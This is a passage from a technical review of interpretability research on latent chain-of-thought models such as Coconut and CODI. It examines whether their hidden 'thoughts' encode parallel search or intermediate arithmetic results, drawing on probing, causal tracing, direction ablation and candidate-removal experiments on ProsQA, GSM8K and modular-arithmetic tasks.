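The gap falls sharply between four and eight layers. The revised main table reports an eight-layer model with 95.2 per cent accuracy, far above the appendix average of 83.4 per cent, so the conclusion may rest on an unusually successful run. At 12 layers, the runs differ so much that their average gap is a poor guide to the gap in any single run.

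The gap shrinks at eight layers both because the models do better without their thoughts and because they do worse with them. Without thoughts, fine-tuned GPT-2 scores 99.0 per cent and the eight-layer models average 67.9, so the eight-layer models have at most a partial shortcut. The appendix results contradict the claim that depth makes no difference, but they don't show that depth produces the kind of shortcut found in GPT-2. Training the deeper models until they match the two-layer model's accuracy would make the comparison fairer.

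Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the width, which is the number of entries in each hidden state. For each width, the table gives the models' accuracy with thoughts, in per cent, and the number of points they lost without them:

| Width | Accuracy, 2 layers | Accuracy, 4 layers | Points lost, 2 layers | Points lost, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 55.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
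| 32 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 61.3 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 66.6 | 48.2 | 6.0 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 33.8 | 57.8 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 64.7 | 80.2 |

In theory, a narrow model should struggle, because a sum of node embeddings is easy to separate only if the embeddings point in clearly different directions. Zhu and colleagues' construction makes them orthogonal, which takes at least one dimension per node. The graphs here have about 28 nodes, and the theoretical lower bound on the width grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In practice, the two-layer models began to depend heavily on their latent thoughts only at a width of 256 (about 9 times the number of nodes), and the four-layer models only at 384 (about 14 times).

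The narrow models lose little accuracy without their thoughts because they barely learn the task, so they should not count as examples of a shortcut. The scores without thoughts are also erratic. With two layers, the model of width 256 loses more than the more accurate model of width 384, but only because it scores 27.2 per cent without thoughts and the wider model scores 57.8. If a model without thoughts can output any node, its score will depend partly on which node it happens to output.

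These results do not fit the first version's claim that superposition emerges only when a model's capacity is tightly constrained, because wider models have more capacity yet depend more on their latent thoughts. Depth has a different effect, perhaps because extra layers let a model follow more links in a single pass, while extra width gives each thought more room for separate nodes.

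## Does a spread over several candidates show parallel search?

In models trained from scratch, the latent thoughts spread their probability over the correct next node and its neighbours. A parallel search would produce this spread, but so would simpler processes.

### Three explanations of one reading

Suppose the second latent thought in the Rex puzzle gives wug a share of 0.5 and zug a share of 0.4. If we add "every zug is a fep" to the puzzle, both branches can continue, wug to blicket and zug to fep.

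The model may be pursuing both branches. In that case the next thought contains blicket and fep because this one contains wug and zug.

The spread may instead reflect uncertainty about which single next step will be scored. Training rewarded the model for naming one node, so if it cannot predict whether that node will be wug or zug, it splits probability between them. The split is then a forecast, and later computation need not depend on it.

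A third possibility is that the model merely lists the neighbours of the current node. It finds the statements that begin "every dax is a" and returns the words that follow. This takes one lookup, and the result should be the same whether the question is about blicket or fep.

We can't tell these explanations apart from the reading alone. They differ in what changes the split and in what the split later affects. Different explanations can also be true of different steps in the same model. For example, a model might list neighbours at the first step and search from there.

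### What the training loss rewards

The argument in this subsection is reasoning from the loss function, not an experimental result. Suppose that m nodes are equally likely to be the next step, and the model has found nothing in the input that tells them apart. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is −ln q_v when the correct node is v and the model gave it probability q_v. On average the loss is

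L = −(1/m) · Σ_v ln q_v = ln m + D(u ‖ q)

where u is the distribution that gives each of the m nodes 1/m, and D is the KL divergence. The divergence is zero only if q equals u, so the best the model can do is to give every node 1/m. With two nodes, an even split costs 0.69 nats on average and a 90/10 split costs 1.20. A model that splits evenly need not have followed either branch. It has only learned that it can't predict which one comes next.

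Rizvi-Martel and colleagues train their from-scratch models to use i latent thoughts to predict the i-th node on the path. After one thought, the candidates are the direct successors of the starting node, which the model can look up in the puzzle. The loss would produce a spread over these successors even in a model that does no searching.

Later steps are harder to explain this way. To spread its probability over the nodes two arrows away, the model must compute which nodes those are. Say the start has two successors, each with two successors. A model that follows only one branch and splits its probability between the two nodes there will give the right node almost no probability half of the time, and the loss in those cases is very large. Spreading probability evenly over all four nodes gives a loss of only ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Training therefore favors finding the whole frontier, which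 is a good part of a breadth-first search. But the loss doesn't require the model to use the previous thought to find that frontier, or the final answer to depend on the weaker candidates. A two-layer model probably does use the previous thought, because two layers leave little room for following several arrows in one pass.

Pure hedging also doesn't explain why the correct next node scores above its rivals. Zhu and colleagues found this gap even in the variant they trained to name a random frontier node, where the loss on each step favours an equal split. These thoughts seem to carry some information about which branch leads to the answer, but this result doesn't show whether that information comes from a search or from a cue in the puzzle.

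### A search pattern without the feedback loop

If a pattern is evidence of a mechanism, it should be missing from models that lack the mechanism. Aswal and colleagues applied this test to fine-tuned GPT-2, using Coconut, CODI and several controls.

The main control removes the feedback. It has the same staged training and thought positions as Coconut, but the input at each thought position is a learned vector, called a pause token, instead of the previous hidden state. A second control keeps the feedback but trains the model on a stage other than the current one in 30 per cent of training steps. The comparison also includes the original GPT-2, with no training on the task, and a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

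Aswal and colleagues used the probe of Hao and colleagues, which makes the model write its next step after k thoughts and scores the nodes k arrows from the start. The table gives the entropy of the scores, divided by its maximum so that 1 means an even spread, and the share of puzzles in which the top candidate leads to the answer:

| Model | Entropy after 1, 2, 3 and 4 thoughts | Top candidate correct (%) |
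|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.47, 0.48, 0.26, 0.14 | 65, 63, 85, 93 |
| Pause tokens | 0.51, 0.48, 0.23, 0.13 | 65, 72, 89, 97 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 0.46, 0.32, 0.37, 0.38 | 91, 89, 87, 71 |
| CODI | 0.33, 0.32, 0.22, 0.19 | 64, 51, 67, 79 |
| Written reasoning | 0.15, 0.24, 0.26, 0.27 | 84, 71, 65, 70 |
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33, 0.37, 0.39, 0.40 | 69, 56, 51, 58 |

Coconut shows the pattern that Hao and colleagues described, a broad spread that narrows towards the right branch. The pause-token model shows it just as clearly, although it never feeds a thought back as input. The model trained with the altered curriculum does feed its thoughts back, but the pattern is reversed, and the model gets worse at picking the right branch with each step. The pattern therefore depends more on the order of training than on the feedback.

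The reversal did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The pause-token model again matched Coconut, but with the altered curriculum the top candidate was correct in 91 per cent of puzzles both after one thought and after four.

The probabilities behind the first column further weaken the case for superposition. After one thought, the total probability on all candidates rounds to 0.00 in both Coconut and the pause-token model. The candidates' entropy of about 0.5 must therefore come from rescaled scores, and it describes how each model divides less than half a per cent of its probability. The altered-curriculum model puts 0.97 on the candidates, with 0.85 on correct nodes (those that lead to the answer) and only 0.12 on their competitors. The written-reasoning model puts 0.44 on the candidates, including 0.39 on correct nodes. Aswal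 and colleagues point out that superposition requires incorrect candidates to be present alongside correct ones, but here the total mostly rises and falls with the probability on correct nodes.

The two curricula may give different results because Coconut's training ends with no written steps, while the altered curriculum keeps returning to stages in which the model writes a step after one or two thoughts. A model still trained to write steps at that point will put more probability on category names when the probe makes it write.

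A shortcut could also produce Coconut's rising curve. ProsQA answers are three to six arrows from the start, so the answer can be among the candidates after three or four thoughts but not after one or two. If the model had favoured the answer all along, the candidates' total would be near zero at first and rise sharply once the answer was among them. Aswal and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits both the near-zero early totals and the sharp improvement between the second and third thoughts. Leaving out every candidate that is also the final answer would show whether any of the rise remains.

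The pause-token result shows that the pattern can appear without feedback, so we can't infer from the pattern that recurrent thoughts carry out a search. But GPT-2's 12 layers may be enough for the control to search the graph without feedback, so the result doesn't show that the pattern can appear without search.

### Readable numbers in the controls

On arithmetic, researchers have made a similar claim about CODI, that its latent thoughts serve as a scratchpad for intermediate results. Aswal and colleagues decoded the thoughts on GSM8K problems with the output matrix and checked whether the decoded tokens included a number from the written solution. They also removed the thoughts on both tasks. The table shows accuracy with and without thoughts, in per cent, and how often a thought contained an intermediate result:

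| Model | ProsQA, with | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with | GSM8K, without | Thoughts with a result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 45.4 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 62.1 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| CODI | 79.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – | 28.2 |
| Original GPT-2 | 2.4 | – | 1.4 | – | 0.4 |

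The pause-token model has the most readable thoughts but the lowest GSM8K accuracy of the four latent models. The mismatch between readability and accuracy is greater in Llama, where the altered curriculum gives the best accuracy of the latent models, 51.7 per cent, but only 9.0 per cent of its thoughts contain an intermediate result. Coconut has an accuracy of 33.2 per cent, and 72.5 per cent of its thoughts contain an intermediate result. Even the original Llama, which was never trained with latent thoughts, produces an intermediate result at 30.7 per cent of the positions.

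In GPT-2, about 70 to 75 per cent of CODI's thoughts at every other position contain a result, compared with fewer than 1 per cent at the positions between them. Coconut and the written-reasoning model also alternate, though less sharply, so CODI's special training cannot be the only cause. In Llama, CODI does not alternate strictly. The results also do not follow the order of the written steps. In GPT-2, the first CODI reading matched the first written step in 63.9 per cent of problems, but the reading two positions later matched its corresponding step in only 15.3 per cent, and by the end the readings matched in almost none.

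To test for superposition on arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues also counted thoughts that contained at least two different intermediate results. The share was 10.7 per cent for Coconut and 23.1 per cent for the pause-token model. Two numbers from one written solution are successive steps of the same calculation rather than rival candidates like wug and zug, so a high share would not have shown parallel search, and a low share is only weak evidence against it.

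The controls show that an intermediate number in a latent thought is not evidence of recurrence, and that how often such numbers appear does not predict how well a model performs. They do not prove that the numbers are unused. Without its thought positions, the pause-token model loses 5 points on GSM8K in GPT-2 and 22.8 in Llama, so those positions contribute to its performance.

### Restoring the thoughts in another puzzle

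As in other studies, removing the thoughts made almost no difference on ProsQA, except for the model trained with the altered curriculum. That model solved 32 puzzles only with its thoughts and 11 only when they were removed.

To see whether the thoughts influence the answer when they are present, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, which copies hidden states from one run into another. The clean run processes one puzzle, say Rex's. The corrupted run processes a different puzzle with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, but with the hidden states at chosen positions copied from the clean run. For each run, they measured the average KL divergence of its output from the clean output, and defined the indirect effect as

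IE = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted

An effect of 1 means the copied states fully restore the clean output, and 0 means they do nothing. A negative value means they make the output worse.

For Coconut on ProsQA, the average divergence was 15.3 in the corrupted run. It fell to 1.6 when the researchers restored all the question positions (an effect of 0.90), but only to 14.2 when they restored all the latent thoughts (an effect of 0.07). On GSM8K, restoring the thoughts had a larger effect than restoring the question, 0.69 compared with 0.52, so clean thoughts could partly override a question about something else.

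The paper describes the thoughts as the strongest positions for CODI on GSM8K as well, but in its appendix the thoughts average 0.48 and the question averages 0.60. In the Llama version of Coconut, the thoughts reach only about 0.20.

This test is demanding on ProsQA because the divergence covers the content of the answer. If the answer is a sentence such as "Rex is a blicket", the thoughts would have to restore Rex's name as well as the category. A thought that carried "blicket" but left everything else to be read from the question could score close to zero. Corrupting a single arrow and leaving the names alone would be a fairer test. The ProsQA thoughts did have a small effect when only the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part was copied.

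### Amplifying the sensitive directions

Another experiment asks which directions inside a thought can influence the answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to a thought shows how a small change in each direction would affect the loss. For each thought position, Aswal and colleagues collected the gradients from many examples and kept the few directions that account for 95 per cent of them (measured by squared size). If the columns of B are these directions, they change a thought h to

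h′ = h + (α − 1) · B Bᵀ h

Setting α to 0 deletes the part of the thought that lies along the sensitive directions, and setting it above 1 amplifies that part. The same number of random directions serves as a control.

Coconut's thoughts have about 12 sensitive directions out of 768 on ProsQA and about 127 on GSM8K. Deleting these directions left ProsQA accuracy at 98.0 per cent but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 per cent, close to the 7.7 per cent without any thoughts. Deleting random directions reduced GSM8K accuracy only to 34.6 per cent. So most of what the thoughts contribute on arithmetic lies in about a sixth of their dimensions.

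Amplification did affect ProsQA answers, but only when it was extreme. It changed 0.2 per cent of Coconut's answers at α = 10, 17.2 per cent at α = 50 and 34.4 per cent at α = 100, compared with 1.2 per cent for random directions. For the pause-token model the figure reached 49.4 per cent, while CODI's answers hardly changed. With the altered curriculum the control failed, because random directions affected the answers more than the sensitive ones did.

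Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree, and that asking whether a model uses or bypasses them is the wrong question. Coconut's ProsQA thoughts can affect the answer, since a strong enough push along the right directions changes it. In their view, earlier studies that found no effect from removing the thoughts could not distinguish a model that cannot use them from one that can reach the answer another way.

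A yes-or-no answer to whether a model depends on its thoughts can mislead, as the altered-curriculum model on GSM8K shows. Deleting the sensitive directions reduces its accuracy from 30.8 to 9.9 per cent, which suggests that it depends heavily on its thoughts. Yet removing the thoughts entirely raises its accuracy to 39.1 per cent, so they seem to hurt its performance. Both can be true if the model relies on its thoughts whenever they are present and solves the problem another way when they are absent.

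For ProsQA, though, the graded view changes less than it seems to. The sensitive directions normally make up 2.6 per cent of the length of a Coconut thought. At α = 50, they alone are 1.3 times as long as the whole original thought, far outside anything the model produces by itself. A reaction to such an input shows that the thought could influence the answer, but not that it normally does. In normal runs, deleting these directions changes nothing. The researchers acknowledge that such interventions can push a model outside its usual range.

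They also examined how the thoughts change from step to step. On ProsQA, copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any map they fitted, for Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model. In Coconut, 68.9 per cent of the variance between thoughts came from stable differences between puzzles, and 22.6 per cent from differences between steps that were the same for every puzzle. The remaining 8.5 per cent depended on the combination of puzzle and step. If the thoughts encoded a breadth-first search, the newly reached nodes would contribute mostly to this last part, because they change with each step and differ between puzzles. A small component could still matter, but a thought that barely changes is a poor fit for a search that advances one arrow at a time.

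Aswal and colleagues suggest more generally that thoughts with weak influence have stable geometry, while influential ones have richer dynamics. This pattern held in GPT-2 but not consistently in Llama, so it is not yet a reliable way to recognise influential thoughts.

### Models trained from scratch

These experiments used only models that began as pretrained GPT-2 or Llama. Their controls undermine the pattern as evidence of search in fine-tuned Coconut, where removing the thoughts makes no difference. The controls do not cover models trained from scratch, in which removing the thoughts has a large effect.

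Training a two-layer pause-token model from scratch would supply part of the missing evidence. Extra positions let a model compute more in parallel, but without feedback it should still struggle to follow three or four arrows. If it failed where Coconut succeeded, that would show that the task requires feedback. The model might still spread its first reading over the neighbours of the start, which would show that the spread doesn't require feedback, as the 1/m argument predicts.

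Researchers also need to control for the training target. They could train the same two-layer model with a loss on the final answer only, so that the thoughts are not rewarded for predicting a next node. A spread over the frontier would then be much harder to explain as hedging. But the model may not learn the task without the intermediate targets, and a model that fails the task would tell us little.

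Neither control would show that the model uses more than one of the candidates in a thought, because a model that follows a single branch also needs feedback.

### Removing one candidate

A more direct test would change one candidate inside a latent thought and leave the others alone. Most existing interventions are coarser. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one whole latent thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20 per cent of their answers or more, but on commonsense questions the share was mostly under 10 per cent. In several cases the middle thoughts mattered most. This method locates the steps that matter, but it can't separate the effects of wug and zug, because zeroing a thought removes both.

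From-scratch models are the best place for the finer test, because each node is a single token with its own embedding. Write the latent thought t as a sum of node embeddings plus a remainder, and let c be the coefficient of zug. The altered thought is

t′ = t − c · u_zug

rescaled to its original length. If the embeddings are orthogonal and have length one, c is the inner product of t with u_zug. If they overlap, the inner product is misleading. With an overlap of 0.3 between wug and zug, a thought made only of wug would appear to contain 0.3 of zug, and subtracting that would push the thought away from zug. Fitting the coefficients of all the nodes at once avoids this.

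The Rex puzzle with the extra statement can then have two versions that differ only in the question. One asks whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, and the answer lies beyond wug. The other asks whether Rex is a fep or a gorple, and the answer lies beyond zug. If the model carries both branches forward, removing a candidate should matter only where the answer depends on it:

| Removed from the second thought | Blicket or gorple? | Fep or gorple? |
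|---|---|---|
| wug | Falls towards chance | Unchanged |
| zug | Unchanged | Falls towards chance |
| An unrelated node | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If the split is only a forecast or a list, later thoughts do not depend on it, and every cell should read "unchanged". A drop in every cell would mean the model is sensitive to any disturbance.

The most informative puzzles are those the model solves even though the answer lies beyond the weaker candidate. For example, the second thought might have 0.5 on wug and 0.4 on zug, with the answer, fep, reached through zug. If removing zug makes the model fail and removing wug does not, the model was relying on the lower-weighted branch, which a model that follows only its top candidate could not do. The test requires puzzles where both candidates have substantial weight, and these may be uncommon at later steps because the correct node dominates there.

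A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one. The model might restore zug from the question at the next step, so researchers would have to repeat the removal at later thoughts. The removal would also miss any part of the candidate that lies outside its token embedding.

An informal project of about 20 hours tried the reverse on a two-layer Coconut model trained by Zhu and colleagues. The researcher generated graphs in which the wrong option lies at the end of a chain that can't be reached from the start. In the Rex puzzle, this would be like adding "every yump is a gorple" when nothing makes Rex a yump. The researcher then added the embedding of a node at the top of that chain to an early thought. In the example shown, the model's attention spread from the added node along the chain in the following steps, as if the search had reached it. Adding a vector with the same norm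 as the thought did not change the outcome in this example, but replacing the whole thought did.

On average over many graphs, a strong enough addition made the last thought favour the wrong option, but the effect shrank at still higher strengths, and results varied widely between graphs. This suggests that the model's later thoughts depend on which nodes the earlier ones contain, and that the model can continue from a node that someone has added to a blend. The experiment doesn't show which blends the model forms by itself.

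The same project came closer to a removal test when it kept only the strongest node in each thought and discarded the rest. If the model relies on the weaker nodes, this should hurt performance whenever the path to the answer runs through one of them. The measurements were too noisy to show a clear effect, and they averaged over graphs instead of separating those in which a discarded node mattered.

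There are other reasons for caution. The researcher measured how closely the thoughts matched each option but never had the model produce an answer. The generated graphs differed from the training puzzles, and on the broader ones the model failed even without interference. Some unreachable nodes scored well above zero from the start, and the node embeddings overlapped, so adding one node also added a little of others. A modest extension would repeat the experiment on the original puzzles, record the model's answers, and use an unrelated node of the same size as a control.

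## What do the tools find on arithmetic, where latent thoughts matter?

Fine-tuned models need their latent thoughts for arithmetic, though they hardly need them for ProsQA. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that replacing the thoughts with averages lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points on GSM8k-Aug, a large set of school maths problems with worked solutions. A number in these thoughts could therefore be one the model needs.

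A model can need its latent thoughts without benefiting from them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer with or without thoughts, only CODI on GPT-2 clearly did better with them (33.7 against 27.8 per cent). Readable numbers are also weak evidence on their own, since Aswal and colleagues found many in a model that never feeds its thoughts back.

Superposition is harder to define in arithmetic than in ProsQA. In one problem, Grayson recycles three cans worth two cents each and five bottles worth three cents each every week, and the question is how much she earns in four weeks. One route adds up a week's earnings, 6 + 15 = 21, and multiplies by four to get 84. Another adds four weeks of cans to four weeks of bottles, 24 + 60 = 84. A latent thought that held 21 and 24 as alternative next results would be in superposition, while one that held 6 and 15 would only contain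 two parts of the same calculation.

### Searching for a written solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output matrix to each thought and kept the ten most probable tokens. In three of their four models, these tokens cover at least 90 per cent of the probability for the median problem. (CODI on Llama spreads its probability so widely that the same share takes 5,000 tokens.) They then searched the lists backwards for a known solution:

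1. Check that the final answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position.
2. Look at earlier positions for the numbers that the last step combines.
3. Do the same for the steps that produced those numbers, always requiring a step's inputs to appear before its result.

The search ignores operators such as plus and minus because the readings rarely contain them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran it once using only numbers found in the thoughts and once also accepting inputs from the question.

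In their main example, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut on GPT-2 gave these readings, the first six from the latent thoughts and the seventh from the position where the last thought is the input:

| Reading | Most probable token | Numbers from the solution (rank) |
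|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that precedes an answer | 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd) |
| 2 | 30 | 30 (1st) |
| 3 | End-of-text marker | – |
| 4 | Marker that precedes an answer | 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd) |
| 5 | 40 | 40 (1st) |
| 6 | Marker that precedes an answer | 30 (2nd) |
| 7 | 70 | 70 (1st) |

This looks like a compressed written solution. The two products don't depend on each other, so a model working in parallel could have computed both in one thought, but here they appear one after the other. Reading 1 does contain both 3 and 10, but they are inputs to the same multiplication, not alternatives.

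For this model, the search found the original worked solution in 54 per cent of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions (each problem has up to ten) raised this to 65 per cent, and letting the search take inputs from the question raised it to 93 per cent. The other three models seem to store results but seldom inputs. The search succeeded for 65 to 71 per cent of their correct answers when it could take inputs from the question, but for only 8 to 17 per cent when it could not.

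Some of the failures come from the search itself. In a problem about three people's crabs, the worked solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The readings contained 36, 46 and 122 but not 76, probably because the model added all three numbers in one step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on how interpretable the thoughts are.

### How often would the search succeed by chance?

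A small number has many chances to appear by accident in seven lists of ten tokens. When the search can take inputs from the question, it needs to find only one more number for a correctly answered two-step problem, the intermediate result. To estimate how often accidental matches occur, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases. If the five searches were independent, each would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time.

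This baseline is probably too low. The search first looks for the final answer at the answer position, where the model's own correct answer always appears but the answer to an unrelated problem seldom does. Most of the random solutions would therefore fail before the search reached the thoughts. A stricter baseline would use false solutions that reach the right answer from the numbers in the question, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 80 − 10 = 70 for the Carmen problem. If the search found these nearly as often as real solutions, the high success rates would mean little.

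The search found a valid solution in 24 to 36 per cent of the problems that the models got wrong. But it could succeed only if its first step found the correct answer among the top ten tokens, which happened in only 46.5 to 56.0 per cent of these problems. Among those, the success rate was between 43 and 77 per cent. That is much closer to the rate for problems the models got right, so the thoughts may often contain the right intermediate results even when the final answer is wrong.

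One such error comes close to showing two rival answers. Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. Coconut correctly found 5 × 8 = 40 but then added it to 100 instead of subtracting it, so it answered 140 rather than 60. Just before the answer, 140 ranked near the top of the list and 60 a few places below. This may be ordinary uncertainty about the answer, so it doesn't show that the thoughts followed both calculations.

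The search also succeeds less often on longer solutions. For Coconut on GPT-2, it succeeded for 99 per cent of correct answers at two steps but only 38 per cent at five. For CODI on GPT-2, the rate fell from 85 to 20 per cent. Longer solutions have more numbers to find, but this explains only part of the drop. If each of four intermediate results appeared in CODI's readings independently with probability 0.85, the search would still succeed on 52 per cent of five-step problems.

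### Changing the question to check a step

A search for known solutions cannot show how a model reached an unexpected answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that works forwards. It takes the most probable whole number in each thought as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then tests these calculations by changing numbers in the question. A calculation passes if the most probable number changes to the result that the calculation gives with the new numbers. Finally, the method links the steps that lead to the model's answer.

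In their example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded, and the question asks for the total. In CODI on Llama, the third thought reads 17. This could come from 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, from 5 + 22 − 10:

| Change to the question | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
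| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The readings matched 22 − 5 every time and the other calculation only once. The method then confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this to 460 problems in which every number is distinct and fits in one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could assemble a verified solution for 93 per cent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three tests, 84 per cent if it had to pass two, and 67 per cent if it had to pass all three. The strictest figure is the most informative, because 5 + 22 − 10 in the medal example would have passed the loosest standard. They found verified solutions for wrong answers much less often, by up to 62 percentage points.

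The tests show that a reading depends on the question as a calculation predicts, but they don't show that the model's answer depends on the reading. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. The method also can't detect superposition, because it accepts only one result per thought.

The order of the medal readings doesn't quite fit a strict step-by-step account. The second thought already reads 39, one position before 17 appears, although the worked solution needs 17 to get 39. The method ignored this early 39 because it found no calculation that could have produced it. When the researchers changed Ali's medals to 23, the second thought changed to 41, the correct new sum. So the model seems to have computed the sum, at least roughly, while processing the question, and then produced it again after 17. A sequence of verified steps can therefore leave out work that the model did in its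 layers.

### Replacing an intermediate result

A short, informal study of CODI on the same Llama model tested whether the stored results affect the answer. The researchers filled 20 templates with small numbers to make 1,000 three-step problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 in the third thought and 16 in the fifth, and this pattern held across the templates.

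The researchers then replaced one thought at a time with an average from other problems. Accuracy fell only when those problems had different intermediate results and the replaced thought was the third or fifth. Putting a different second result into the fifth thought also changed some answers to the number that result implied, far more often than a random vector did. Most answers did not change to match the new result, perhaps because the model could still work from the question.

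To limit that possibility, they averaged the model's processing of the question over many versions with different numbers, which kept the type of problem but removed its specific values. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in normal use. Thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, but thoughts from problems with different results did not help.

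This is better evidence than a reading alone, because it shows that the numbers in the thoughts can determine the answer. The numbers are successive results of one calculation, stored in separate thoughts. But the templates all had the same structure, and each problem had only one obvious solution.

### What happens on longer chains

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on a task where every step depends on the one before. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. It starts with s₁ = x₁ and repeatedly computes

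s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 55, which becomes 5, and s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The main model was a transformer with three layers and six latent thoughts.

With three inputs, the logit lens found s₂ in all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The last input, x₃, was absent from the thoughts. At the answer position, the model read x₃ directly from the question and combined it with s₂. When Liang and Pan changed x₃ and then restored the original thoughts, this never recovered the correct answer. Restoring the answer position's hidden state after the second layer always did.

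They also took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and copied a hidden state from one into the other. Copying the first thought changed the answer to that of the problem it came from in 80.1 per cent of cases, and copying the second did so in 71.5 per cent. Copying the fifth did so in only 0.5 per cent, even though s₂ was still readable there with the lens. The later thoughts still held usable information. When the answer position could attend to only one thought, accuracy was 94 per cent with the third and 47 per cent with the fifth. The thoughts probably contain several copies of s₂, so that replacing a late copy leaves the earlier ones in place, while replacing the first also changes the copies computed from it. A test that changes one thought at a time can therefore miss information the model can use.

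On problems with one more step, most trained models showed s₂ early in the thoughts and s₃ near the end, in the expected order. On problems with four or more steps, even those with 31, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Allowing up to 20 thoughts did not reliably make the earlier ones readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this to the information lost at each step. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 gives only five possible results, so ten starting values lead to each one. Of the possible inputs from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information. The chance that none of the last three steps loses information is about 7 per cent. The answer therefore depends mostly on recent inputs, and the model can do well without an exact record of the early steps.

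When the divisor is a prime such as 41, no step loses information. Accuracy dropped sharply in this case, and on long chains even the last intermediate result disappeared from the thoughts. A second task, which let the researchers control how many steps lose information, showed the same pattern. The readable sequence of steps on short problems may therefore be a poor guide to longer ones. The sequence also seems to come from the training data, because it remained when Liang and Pan removed CODI's distillation loss but disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write out the steps.

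### A more favourable account

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, conclude that latent thoughts are compressed, faithful versions of written steps. They studied Coconut and CODI on larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each written step, they averaged a few neighbouring thoughts and compared the average with the hidden state at the end of that step in a written solution. The two sets of vectors had similar geometry. A trained linear map from thoughts to written steps raised their cosine similarity by 0.61, and the most probable token matched the written step 38 per cent of the time.

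The improvement in cosine similarity needs a stricter baseline. Hidden states from different problems often share a large common component, so a map that gave the average written step for every problem might also score well. The method also averages neighbouring thoughts, which makes it unsuitable for testing how many candidates a single thought holds.

Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7 per cent of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7 per cent. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the early thoughts are critical, but about nine in ten answers did not depend on any of the thoughts. Small changes to an early thought, aimed at the correct answer, changed 21.5 to 24.1 per cent of answers, more than removing every thought did. The thoughts can therefore influence answers that the model would also reach without them.

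They also moved whole sequences of thoughts from one problem to another and report that this transfers a "reasoning plan". The move changed 2.5 per cent of answers, compared with 95.0 per cent for written reasoning. The shift was towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected if shifts towards and away from it were equally likely.

The most practical result is that adjusting the thoughts while the model runs raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three sets of maths problems, without any retraining. The gains were small but appeared in every model. One adjustment moves a thought in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely, which, as described, requires knowing that answer. The others don't require it, but a slightly better score doesn't show that the thoughts encode written steps.

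### One path or several?

Only Li and colleagues looked directly for competing answers, and they did not do so on arithmetic. Repeated runs on a maths problem produced too many different numbers to sort into two groups, so they used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge. They ran each question several times with random sampling and kept those that sometimes got "yes" and sometimes "no". At each thought t, they measured

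SS(t) = min(p_yes(t), p_no(t))

The score is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability.

Li and colleagues estimated the probabilities in two ways. When they made the model score both answers in its usual answer format, SS was low from the first thought, so the output already favoured one answer. A separate probe of the hidden states gave much higher scores, which fell only at the last thought. They conclude that the output settles on an answer before the underlying representation does, and that the thoughts may keep the alternative available for longer. CODI scored higher on the probe than Coconut.

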